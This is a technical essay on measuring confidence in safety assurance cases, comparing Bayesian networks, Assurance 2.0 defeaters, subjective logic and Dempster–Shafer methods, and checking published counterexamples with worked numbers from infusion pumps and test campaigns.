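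Littlewood and Wright also give a more favourable example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. They call it "reasonably plausible" in their abstract. However, with the printed probabilities, the oracle is correct 38% of the time when the specification is correct and 71% of the time when it is wrong. This association is negative, but they describe it as positive and slightly stronger than in the first example. It is hard to see why a wrong specification would lead to better oracles, and they expect the two kinds of error to go together. If the sign is reversed and everything else is unchanged, their formula gives doubts of 0.12 and 0.13 for the legs alone and 0.091 for the two together. The second leg then removes roughly a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two-thirds.

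They then searched numerically for stranger cases. In one, the assessor starts with a confidence of 0.80. Verification alone raises it to 0.966, and 10,006 successful tests alone raise it to 0.9996. With both, confidence is only 0.967, so adding a successful verification to the tests increases the doubt almost ninetyfold.

Littlewood and Wright attribute the loss of confidence to the tests, which raise some doubt about the oracle and therefore about the specification. Their intermediate figures suggest that the verification contributes more. The tests raise the probability of a wrong specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and adding the verification raises it to 3.7%. Perfect systems are so rare in this example that fewer than 1% of systems built to a correct specification pass verification, which makes a pass over a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong. Verification moves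 the assessor's confidence to about 0.967, whether that means raising it from 0.80 or lowering it from 0.9996.

In another of their cases, verification gives a confidence of 0.67018, and successful testing then raises it to 0.67025. The assessor in this case started with a 43% chance that the specification and the oracle were both wrong.

Real experts may never hold beliefs like these. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the values in the ninetyfold example look unrealistic, and that their results do not show either way whether the problem arises in practice. They also could not find a case in which successful testing, added to a helpful verification, lowered confidence. They prove that this cannot happen for the stronger claim that the system never fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass every test. The more ordinary pattern in the first two rows of the table does carry over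 to real cases. An assessor who wants to know how much a second leg adds to confidence should first estimate the probability that both legs' hidden assumptions are false.

### Networks copied from the argument

Littlewood and Wright could recover either one-legged model from the two-legged one, but they found no standard way to combine two one-legged models into a two-legged one. The variables that link the legs belong to neither leg alone, so whoever combines the models has to add them.

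This is a difficulty for methods that generate a network from a finished assurance argument. In 2011, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed measuring confidence this way in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, arguing that quantitative arguments offer far more than qualitative ones wherever engineers collect data systematically. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe the method, it draws an arc from each claim to the claim it supports, so the network has the same shape as the argument. It also adds variables for whether the argument is sufficient and the context appropriate.

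In the testing example, this method produces arcs from "the specification is correct", "the oracle is correct" and "the software passed its tests" to "the software is correct". The first two claims have no common parent and no arc between them, so the network treats them as independent. The engineers derived the oracle from the specification, but the argument diagram doesn't record this, so a network copied from the diagram omits it too. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that Denney and colleagues accept the complexity of Bayesian networks without gaining their main benefit.

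The objection is strong, but it applies to copying an argument automatically, not to using one as a starting point. An engineer can copy the argument first and then add the missing arcs, but may neglect to add them because the copy already looks complete.

Hobbs and Lloyd's noisy-AND and noisy-OR solve a different problem, that of filling in a large table. The table for a claim with ten premises has 1,024 entries. A noisy-AND replaces them with eleven numbers, the ten weights and the leakage. Diemert and Weber define the leakage as the belief that the claim is false even if every premise is true. In a noisy-OR, it is the belief that the claim is true even if every premise is false. A leakage of 0.02 would lower the earlier result for three premises from 0.612 to 0.60.

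The noisy-AND shortcut assumes that each false premise lowers confidence in the claim by its own fixed proportion, whatever the state of the others. The table for the test result violates this assumption. A faulty oracle lowers a correct system's chance of passing from 100% to 50%, but raises an incorrect system's chance from 5% to 30%. A noisy-AND fitted to the other three entries would give an incorrect system with a faulty oracle a 2.5% chance of passing instead of 30%.

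The weights also do not describe how premises depend on one another. In the form that Diemert and Weber analyse, the network follows the argument's tree, so premises on separate branches are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, say that Hobbs and Lloyd build the network directly, without a separate argument. An engineer working that way can give two premises a common parent.

In *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases*, Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) translated arguments more carefully, first deriving a general probability model from formal definitions of an argument and then expressing it as a Bayesian network. They report sensible results in scenarios where earlier methods gave unrealistic ones. However, the model can account for the oracle's origin only if an engineer supplies that information.

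Bloomfield and Rushby keep simple propagation through the argument as their default. In the testing example, this means averaging 99% for the specification, 92% for the oracle and 97% for the test result, which gives 96%. Raising the oracle to 98% raises the average to 98%. Averaging therefore identifies the oracle as the weak point, as the network does, but it doesn't show how often an incorrect system would pass, which is the question that exposed the shared error. They suggest that drawing the network should be enough to reveal whether a step needs one. This seems right, because an engineer who draws arcs from the specification to both the system and the oracle has found the main problem before filling in any probability tables.

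### Filling in the tables

Ramoni and Riva (2013), in *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks*, point out that the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of parents, and that ordinary methods need every entry before reasoning can start. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, make a similar complaint about using these networks, which also require considerable expertise, in safety cases.

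Noisy gates and default settings make the number manageable. In Diemert and Weber's model argument of about 350 parts, engineers make 971 decisions if they set every parameter of Hobbs and Lloyd's method themselves, and 480 if they use the default settings. Using the defaults means assuming that all of a claim's premises influence it equally.

Some entries can come from data. In the testing network, a company could look up how many of its past specifications turned out to be wrong. It could also plant known faults in a program and count how many get past a trusted oracle, which would estimate the 5% entry. The 30% entry is much harder to estimate, because it describes what happens when the system and the oracle are both wrong, which may have gone unnoticed. It is also behind the published error and accounts for most of the incorrect systems that pass. In a safety case, the entries that describe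 joint failures tend to matter most and have the least data, so they are left to expert judgement.

The expert judgement used to build a Bayesian network needs its own support. Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2020 that using a network in an assurance case adds a sideclaim that the network is valid and suits the purpose. An obvious defeater for this sideclaim is that two experts would have filled in the probability table differently.

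Ramoni and Riva also object, much as Hafver and colleagues do, that a probability does not show how reliable it is. Separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, would at least let readers see when a probability is a guess. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses such numbers to revise confidence while a system is operating. The engineers would still have to find out which of their judgements rest on the same specification.

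An assessor can make up for some of the guesswork with sensitivity analysis, which means varying an entry over its plausible range and checking whether the decision changes. As the 30% entry varies from 5% to 100%, the probability that a system which passed is correct stays between 99.4% and 99.9%. The exact value doesn't matter to a customer who requires 99%, but it does to one who requires 99.7%, because the result drops below that once the entry exceeds about 47%. The prior for the specification matters more, since lowering it from 99% to 90% reduces the result from 99.8% to 98.3%. A company with limited time would therefore do better to review its specification than to argue about the 30%.

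Varying one entry at a time can miss problems that appear only when several entries change together, and Littlewood and Wright needed a systematic search to find their strangest cases. They prefer to derive a formula where possible, and warn that a single numerical run through a network can give a false sense of security. Sensitivity analysis also doesn't test the graph itself. Someone who forgot the arc from the specification to the oracle could vary every remaining number over a reasonable range, find that the decision never changed, and still miss the most common way for incorrect systems to pass.

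## Handling doubts that cannot be eliminated

No amount of testing or modelling removes every doubt. A system built to survive the failure of one sensor may lose two, and a person who checks requirements by hand may miss an error. Developers must decide what to do about the remaining defeaters, and assessors must judge how much those defeaters should lower their confidence.

### Four responses to a surviving defeater

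Suppose a reviewer of an infusion pump writes, "The alarm may stay silent when the battery is low." Nobody has investigated this yet, so the developers should gather evidence by testing the alarm on a nearly flat battery. If the alarm sounds every time, they can refute the defeater. If it stays silent, more testing will not help, and they have three options left.

When developers cannot eliminate a doubt, they can change the system, for example by giving an alarm its own battery. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) also suggests adding a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during operation and masks it.

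The developers can weaken the claim and say only that the pump is safe on mains power. The doubt then moves to a new premise, that nurses keep the pump plugged in. Hafver and colleagues would allow this assumption if somebody can reliably enforce it, or can notice when it fails and respond. A sentence in the manual would hardly be reliable enforcement. Hafver and colleagues would also let the developers make the case conditional on somebody else, such as the hospital, controlling whether the pump stays plugged in.

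Finally, the developers can accept the doubt and record their reasons. It then becomes a residual doubt.

### Why everything above an open defeater is unsupported

In Assurance 2.0, the claim about the alarm and every claim above it count as unsupported until the developers have dealt with the defeater, so a single doubt can delay a case that has no other problems.

Assurance 2.0 does not call these claims false, because that would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, "if A then B" does not imply "if not A then not B". In the two-hazard example, a system that still has hazard B is not necessarily unsafe, since that hazard may never cause an accident.

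Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that doubt could arguably spread downwards too, because a mistake near the top may leave everything below it supporting the wrong claim. They leave this to human judgement, since no calculation can determine which parts of a case need correcting.

Their software treats each step of an argument as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. If a step has no defeaters, an assessor therefore can't tell whether reviewers approved it or never looked at it. The software also scores an accepted doubt as false, as if somebody had refuted it, so the claims above it count as supported again. Whether those claims should count as supported then depends on whether the reasons for accepting the doubt are good.

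### Grading the doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to consider how likely they are to be wrong in accepting a doubt, together with the worst that could happen if they are. This risk must be below a threshold of concern. They use four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold, so developers must eliminate or mitigate it. | The pump's alarm stays silent on a low battery. |
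| Minor | One doubt is tolerable, but many together might exceed the threshold. | A static-analysis tool cannot decide whether a piece of code is safe, so a person reviews it. |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in number and total severity. | People have reviewed ten such pieces of code. |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold. | The tool has produced warnings about coding style. |

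In their examples from static analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 human reviews might be acceptable but 100 would not. If each review independently has a one in a thousand chance of missing a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one missed fault is about 1% with 10 reviews and 9.5% with 100.

At the final assessment, only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain. These conditions do not limit the total doubt across groups. A developer could divide 100 reviews into ten groups, one for each part of the software, and call each group manageable. An assessor should therefore add up the doubt from all the groups before accepting any of them.

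### What an accepted doubt does to risk

Bloomfield and Rushby take a formula from the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on nuclear software to show how doubt about an argument affects overall risk:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is not. Suppose an argument concludes that the risk of a serious accident is one in a million. An assessor is 95% confident that the argument is correct and thinks the risk would be 10% if it were wrong.

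R = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

The overall risk is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the risk claimed in the argument. More than 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

| Change | Overall risk per million |
|---|---|
| None | 5,001 |
| The system is ten times safer if the argument is correct | 5,000 |
| Confidence in the argument rises from 95% to 99% | 1,001 |
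| The risk if the argument is wrong falls from 10% to 0.1% | 51 |

Making an already safe design safer barely reduces the total risk. A backup that works even if the safety argument is wrong, such as an independent device that shuts the pump down, reduces it much more.

The formula also shows whether a doubt is negligible. Even a doubt with a one in a thousand chance of being true adds 100 per million to the overall risk if it would bring a 10% risk of an accident. To add no more than one per million, its probability would have to be at most one in 100,000.

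R(not ok) is hard to estimate because an argument can fail in many ways, with different effects on risk. A lost test report may leave the pump as safe as before, but an alarm that fails to sound makes it less safe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe R(not ok) as the risk "absent this argument", but that differs from the risk given that the argument is wrong. Without any argument, an assessor might rely on the record of similar pumps. Learning that an argument is wrong is often a bad sign about the pump itself, so an estimate of R(not ok) based on that record could be too low.

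### Scoring disbelief and ignorance separately

P(ok) is a single number, so it does not show how much an assessor knows. Hafver and colleagues mention a formula that gives a claim a probability of 0.5 whenever the justification for a step fails, treating 0.5 as complete ignorance. If the subclaims have a probability of 0.9 and the justification 0.85, the claim's probability is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.84. They advise against the formula because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports.

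Audun Jøsang's subjective logic instead divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. "Ignorance" is a clearer name for the last part. After r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

- Belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- Disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- Ignorance = 2 / (r + s + 2)

To convert an opinion to a single probability, one normally adds half the ignorance to the belief. The table shows this calculation for the claim that the next nurse will read a pump's display correctly.

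| Nurses who read the display correctly | Belief | Disbelief | Ignorance | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None tested | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 out of 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 899 out of 998 | 0.899 | 0.099 | 0.002 | 0.9 |

The last two rows have the same probability, but one more failure would lower it to 0.82 after eight successes and leave it at about 0.90 after 998 trials. Someone deciding whether to run more tests needs to know how many trials the probability is based on.

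Dempster–Shafer theory is an older way of recording ignorance. An analyst divides a total "mass" of one among possible answers and sets of answers. Given a blurred picture of a traffic light, she might assign 0.5 to red, 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.2 to "any colour". Belief in an answer is the mass that supports it specifically, so her belief in red is 0.5. Plausibility is one minus the belief in the opposite. No mass specifically supports "yellow or green", so the plausibility of red is 1. For a claim that is either true or false, plausibility equals belief plus ignorance.

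Suppose 6 of 8 nurses read the display correctly in one hospital, and 7 of 8 in another. The formulas above give 0.6 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.2 ignorance for the first hospital, and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. Dempster's rule combines the two sources by multiplying every pair of masses:

| | Second hospital: true, 0.7 | Second hospital: false, 0.1 | Second hospital: unknown, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
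| First hospital: true, 0.6 | 0.42 true | 0.06 conflict | 0.12 true |
| First hospital: false, 0.2 | 0.14 conflict | 0.02 false | 0.04 false |
| First hospital: unknown, 0.2 | 0.14 true | 0.02 false | 0.04 unknown |

The totals are 0.68 for true, 0.08 for false, 0.04 for unknown and 0.20 for conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.8, giving a belief of 0.85 and a plausibility of 0.90.

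Subjective logic has a different rule for independent evidence, which here amounts to adding the counts. With 13 successes and 3 failures, belief is 0.72 and plausibility is 0.83.

Adding the counts is right here. Only 81% of the nurses read the display correctly, so a belief of 0.85 is too high. Dempster's rule treats the hospitals' results as independent evidence about a single fact, which suits two inspections of the same weld better than two samples of nurses. When the sources don't conflict, the rule gives the same result as multiplying the doubts. Assessors who score ignorance separately therefore still have to choose a combination rule, and researchers have proposed many alternatives to Dempster's, partly because of counterexamples to it.

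Unlike a count of defeaters, separate scores can also distinguish a doubt that nobody has investigated (ignorance) from one that turned out to be true (disbelief). The tool described in *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from the German research institute fortiss, calculates all three scores from the number of defeaters that developers have ruled out, for example 15 out of 29. An assessor would still need to know how many of the other 14 turned out to be true and how many nobody has checked.

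### Rating confidence in words

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets engineers rate claims and evidence as zero, very low, low, medium, high, very high or certain. Each rating stands for a fuzzy set, which a value can partly belong to. In one example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 belong fully to "high", and values slightly outside that range belong partly.

Engineers write the rules for combining ratings, and anyone can read them. For example, an argument about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, depends on two claims. The first is that the system behaves well on its own, and the second is that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second claim is at least high, the overall rating is the rating for the first claim. Otherwise it is the lower of the two ratings. A weighted average could not easily express this rule.

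Certus also has a ready-made rule that scores the words from 0 to 6, averages the scores and rounds down. Medium (3) and very low (1) give low (2), but certain (6) and zero (0) give medium (3), which is absurd if the claim needs both premises. An engineer can avoid this only by choosing another rule, such as taking the lowest rating.

In 2024, Diemert and three colleagues published 12 rules for how defeaters should affect quantitative confidence. Certus checks every combination rule against them before it calculates anything. Its treatment of defeaters has three main features:

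- A defeater lowers confidence in the claim it attacks, whereas ordinary evidence raises it.
- Engineers rate how credible each defeater is, so a doubt can be weak without being ruled out.
- Resolving a defeater earns limited credit. In the cruise-control example, confidence in a claim cannot rise above high just because the only doubt about it has very low credibility.

Diemert and Weber's limit on credit conflicts with the Baconian score, in which eliminating every identified doubt gives total confidence. Their position is more convincing, because an author who lists only one weak doubt and refutes it has shown very little.

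Confidence ratings are still arbitrary when they are expressed in words instead of numbers. When Diemert and Weber translate an earlier numerical example into words, a belief of 0.6 becomes "medium", although 0.6 is fully "high" in their illustration. Two engineers who both write "high" may also have different ranges in mind unless they agree on the boundaries beforehand.

### Updating confidence during operation

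An accepted doubt may become more serious after release, for instance if nurses start using the pump on battery power more often than expected. Developers can watch for this with a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that they attach to a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), by a team at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, uses such indicators to update belief, disbelief and ignorance while a system operates.

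The team tested the method on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. Before operation, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. The team then added some ignorance by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

During operation, the monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method adds the new counts to the old ones, then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. If three of the ten frames are violations, then without the manual adjustment, adding the counts only lowers the belief from 0.956 to 0.955. The disbelief from the new frames is 3/12, or 0.25, so a strictly proportional transfer would then lower the belief to about 0.72.

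The team deliberately avoids Bayesian updating here because it wants violations to have an immediate effect and treats their absence as weak evidence that accumulates slowly. In the simulations, belief fell after violations and then gradually recovered, while a short night drive left considerable ignorance because it produced little data.

The method makes sense as an alarm, but its output is a poor measure of whether the claim is true. If a detector finds 95.7% of cones, that does not mean there is a 95.7% chance that its performance is adequate. The formula gives 0.956 whether the required detection rate is 95% or 97%. Starting from no opinion about the detector's rate, the test counts support about 93% confidence that it meets the 95% requirement, but almost no confidence that it meets the 97% requirement.

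Under the monitor's thresholds, a frame without cones counts as a success, so driving along an empty road raises confidence that the system can detect cones. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would also never cause a violation. On a real road, nobody has the simulator's list of where the cones are. The Fraunhofer team acknowledges that the method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds, and that it assumes successive groups of frames are independent.

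### Whether ignorance needs its own number

Bloomfield and Rushby reject these methods for Assurance 2.0 because they want assessors to settle soundness and defeaters before measuring strength. They accept that Dempster–Shafer theory might help with judging evidence, but think it poorly represents the logical steps above the evidence. Proponents of these methods reply, in effect, that a single probability hides how much the assessor doesn't know.

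Bloomfield and Rushby are right about the upper part of the argument. If the list of hazards is incomplete, someone should find the missing hazard rather than assign some belief to "ignorance". But checking the logic first does not solve the problem in the nurse example. Sound arguments could give both displays a probability of 0.9, and an assessor would not see that one figure came from eight trials and the other from 998.

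Ordinary probability can also represent this difference, by using a distribution over possible success rates instead of a single figure. The Fraunhofer team itself points out that each opinion in subjective logic corresponds to such a distribution. The two sides could therefore agree that assessors should record ignorance where evidence enters the argument and use logic to check the steps above it. The amount of ignorance matters when there is still time to gather more evidence, though a decision that has to be made today may depend only on the 0.9 figure.

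With either approach, assessors still have to judge where the numbers came from, because they can assign values for belief, disbelief and ignorance to poor evidence just as easily as a probability. Hafver and colleagues would ask whether the evidence points consistently in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy, and the methods were suitable.

### Doubts that nobody has listed

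The ignorance score mostly measures how little data there is, so it is a poor place to record doubts that nobody has thought of. With 2,440 cones, ignorance falls to 0.0008, even if every picture was taken in daylight and nobody has considered rain. The Fraunhofer team therefore had to add ignorance by hand.

Assurance 2.0 lets developers attach a residual doubt for a general concern they cannot locate more precisely. They can estimate how likely the doubt is to matter, but the method does not supply the estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby tell developers to stop looking for doubts when they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. That point is hard to recognize. Diemert interviewed 19 people who prepare assurance cases and reports that there are no explicit criteria for when to stop searching for defeaters.

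An organisation could roughly estimate P(ok) from its own record. If it had to reopen 3 of its last 50 completed cases because of a doubt nobody had listed, 94% would be a sensible upper limit for the next similar case. The true figure may be lower, since some of the other 47 cases may contain doubts nobody has found yet.

As the overall-risk formula suggests, a more practical response is to limit the harm if an unlisted doubt proves true. An independent shutdown device can help even if nobody predicted why the pump would fail. Releasing the pump to a few wards first also limits the damage, and it produces evidence about whatever happens there, including problems nobody listed.

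Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach for aircraft. If a system has run for a given time without failing and nothing else is known about it, there is only about a 50% chance that it will run for as long again without failing. With 95% prior confidence that it has no critical faults, they expect it to run for about ten times as long. The first few aircraft only need enough assurance for their first few months, and their operating record then supports the next stage.

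A record of past operation covers only the conditions that have occurred. If a pump's alarm fails below 5°C, the fault could go unnoticed for years in heated wards until someone uses the pump in an ambulance in winter.

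## Checking whether the confidence figures can be trusted

If an assessor is 90% confident that a pump is safe and the pump never harms anyone, that outcome can't settle whether 90% was the right figure, because she may have been lucky. In 2016 Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, therefore looked for evidence that the techniques used to produce such figures work. They found very little, so they also tried to make each technique give a result that no sensible engineer would accept.

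### How Graydon and Holloway tested twelve techniques

They collected twelve techniques from fifteen papers by searching the web and publication databases, following references and using alerts for terms such as "safety case". The sample was not systematic, but they were not trying to estimate what share of techniques work. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach, and one, by Shuichiro Yamamoto, uses weighted averages.

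Graydon and Holloway began by reproducing each paper's worked example, and succeeded for ten of the twelve. This was often difficult. Cyra and Górski had not published the functions that turn their verbal ratings into numbers, so Graydon and Holloway had to use the inventors' software. They also had to work out the intended rules in a paper by Zeng, Lu and Zhong from the results, because its equations contained typing errors.

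Graydon and Holloway then varied each example until the output became implausible. Wherever possible they kept the original weights and rules, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example they could reproduce, and Hobbs and Lloyd's example was reproducible but unsuitable for building variants.

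### A failed proof that barely lowers the score

*Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) proposes one of the twelve techniques. An assessor gives each item of evidence three scores, for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, that add up to one. Where an argument covers several hazards, the technique averages their scores, and the published example weights them equally.

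Graydon and Holloway extended this example to 21 hazards. Developers have eliminated the first 20 by design, and a formal proof with a sufficiency of 0.8 supports the claim that each one is eliminated. For hazard 21, a fault tree analysis and tests together give a sufficiency of 0.815. The sufficiency of the whole argument is the average, (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801.

Now suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it was meant to. The proof's sufficiency drops to 0.05, but the overall score drops only to (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues give no exact pass mark, but they reject one argument because its uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes even though the claim about hazard 20 has almost no support.

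Six of the twelve techniques let good evidence for one claim hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. The table gives some of the other results.

| Technique | Change to the example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | Operating history shows that hazard 21 occurs far too often | Sufficiency 0.801 | 0.777 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Confidence that the system meets one of its four safety requirements goes from very high to very low | 98.8% of belief in "very high confidence" | 97.3% |
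| Yamamoto | The responsible engineer thinks that one of ten hazards is not under control | 2.00 on a scale from −2 to 2 | 1.85 |

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in 2025 that this cannot happen in Assurance 2.0, because assessors reject unsound arguments before they calculate anything. Nobody would judge a premise true at a confidence of 0.05, and the bad operating history would count as a defeater.

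The reply defends Bloomfield and Rushby's procedure but not their arithmetic. They accept that most methods, including their own, are "not particularly sensitive to the degree of confidence in one subclaim among many". The next table applies three rules to 21 hazards, 20 of which each have a 0.95 probability of being under control.

| Probability for the remaining hazard | Average | Product | Lowest premise |
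|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.341 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.938 | 0.251 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.907 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

An argument with a premise at 0.05 would never reach this calculation, but one with a premise at 0.70 might, if an assessor judged the premise true but had some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities will reveal such "weakly true" premises. But the average falls by only 0.012, which few people would notice. The assessor could find the weak premise before calculating anything, by sorting the probabilities she had assigned. The product falls more, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby keep it as a supplementary check.

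For an argument over many hazards, then, nearly all the protection comes from first judging that each premise is true. Users of the other techniques could add the same step. Graydon and Holloway wrote that masking is not necessarily a fatal flaw if people allow for it when deciding how to use the figures.

The judgement also depends on what the assessor knows. If she never discovers the mistake in the theorem prover, she will accept the premise as true and may give it 0.8, whichever method she uses.

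### Merging hazards without changing the system

Engineers have some freedom in deciding what counts as one hazard. Graydon and Holloway kept the failed proof for hazard 20 and merged hazards 1 to 19 into one broader hazard. They report that sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence are unchanged. An engineer using the technique would therefore accept the argument with 21 hazards and reject the merged version.

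The average of 0.079 is a mistake. The merger leaves three hazards, whose scores of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815 add up to 1.665. Graydon and Holloway appear to have divided this total by the old count of 21 instead of by 3. The correct average is 0.555, which gives an uncertainty of 0.075 instead of the published 0.868, so the merged argument would probably pass as well.

A smaller version of the problem remains, since a fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is still large for a change of labels. The effect also appears in Yamamoto's technique, where the arithmetic is right. With ten hazards, one of them poorly controlled, merging the other nine lowers the score for the claim about hazards from 1.70 to 0.50. The score for the whole system falls from 1.85 to 1.25, or from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

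The equal weights cause this. If the merged hazard in the first example keeps the combined weight of the 19 it replaced, the score stays at 0.765. Graydon and Holloway used equal weights because every example in the papers that weights hazards weights them equally, and the papers give almost no other guidance on choosing weights.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Replacing the 95% subclaim with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this kind of example contrived and argue that a partition should follow the argument's natural divisions, and that dividing it differently would change confidence in the parts. If someone split a test campaign into ten parts, for example, each part would warrant less confidence than the whole, and confidence in the parent claim would change "appropriately".

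This explanation fails when tested with numbers. A run of 3,000 tests without a failure gives about 95% confidence, in the usual statistical sense, that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Averaging that with the other subclaim at 50% gives 72.5%. If the same campaign is divided into ten runs of 300 tests, each run gives about 26%, and averaging all ten with the other subclaim gives 28%. The drop from 72.5% to 28% is a larger distortion than the one the explanation was meant to account for.

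Bloomfield and Rushby could have given a better answer. A test campaign is a poor example of a partition because its parts all add evidence for one claim. For hazards, their own formula weights each subclaim by its share of the risk. If the 95% subclaim carries half the risk, its ten parts carry a twentieth each, and the result stays at 72.5%. Engineers still have to estimate the shares, but they cannot change the result just by relabelling hazards. The advice to divide naturally helps less, because one competent team may list "fire" as a hazard where another lists "battery fire" and "wiring fire".

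### Doubting the hazard list

The last of the three counterexamples concerns a Bayesian network that Zhao and colleagues published in *A New Approach to Assessment of Confidence in Assurance Cases* (2012). The network represents the argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list of hazards is complete from 99.9% to 0.1% and changed nothing else. Confidence in safety fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone who has almost no confidence that the list is complete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

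The network starts with a 90% probability that the developers have eliminated A and B. A table then gives the probability that the premises are adequate:

- If the list is complete, the premises are adequate.
- If the list is incomplete and engineers could obtain the missing information, the premises are adequate with probability 0.8.
- If the list is incomplete and nobody could obtain the missing information, the premises again count as adequate.

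The published results fit a 20% chance that the missing information is obtainable. If the list is incomplete, the premises are then adequate with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96, so confidence in safety cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.96 = 86.4%. However, Graydon and Holloway's printed inputs give the chance that the information is obtainable as 85%. With that value, confidence in safety would fall from 90.0% to 74.7%, which is less extreme but still far too high.

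The rule about unobtainable information is especially odd, since a hazard that nobody could have discovered can still injure people. The rule makes more sense if the output measures whether the claim is *justified* by what anyone could have known, as the final node's label, "Justified Claim", suggests. But an assessor who reads the figure as the probability that the system is safe would be badly misled.

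Zhao and colleagues called the table "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss its entries in practice. So the counterexample shows what happens when someone copies placeholder values, but it doesn't refute Bayesian networks in general. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly conclude that a generic network cannot suit every argument.

Their own method treats the completeness of the list as a sideclaim and multiplies by it. With 85% confidence in the list, confidence in safety is 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%, and with 99.9% it is 89.9%. They would reject the third version as unsound. (They misquote its 0.1% as 0.01%, which makes no difference to the point.)

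Multiplication is much more sensitive here than the network by Zhao and colleagues, but it too makes an extreme assumption. Both calculations are special cases of one formula, which requires the probability that the system is safe when the list is incomplete and hazards A and B are gone. Multiplication sets this probability to zero, and the network in effect sets it to 0.96.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Safety if an incomplete list always means danger | Safety if half of such systems are safe | Safety with the 0.96 implied by the network |
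|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 76.5% | 83% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 45% | 86.4% |

The choice between the two defaults matters more than anything else in the calculation when the list is doubtful, though it hardly matters when the list is trustworthy. Zero is the safer default, but an assessor with a doubtful list should estimate the missing probability instead of accepting either one.

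Bloomfield and Rushby accept the sideclaim at 85% and reject the one at 0.01%, but they give no threshold in between, and two assessors could easily draw the line in different places. The number does provide some protection here, because a weak sideclaim lowers the result proportionally, whereas a weak hazard premise is masked by averaging.

### How much a counterexample proves

A single implausible result shows that a technique cannot be trusted in every case, but it does not show how often the technique fails. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might work well on ordinary arguments and fail only on extreme ones, but they say that showing this would take studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments. They put the burden of proof on the people who propose a technique, which seems fair when its output may determine whether a dangerous system goes into service.

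Calling a result implausible also requires a view of what the right result would be. In one counterexample to Cyra and Górski's technique, an assessor is sure that 4 of 20 hazards are under control, has "very high" confidence about 13 and "high" confidence about 3. The technique gives only "very low" confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway object that small doubts have grown into a large one, but the low rating could be correct, because small independent doubts add up when every hazard must be under control. Their stronger objection is that the technique gives the same rating to a system with almost no evidence that one of its hazards is under control, although the developers of the two systems would need to do quite different work.

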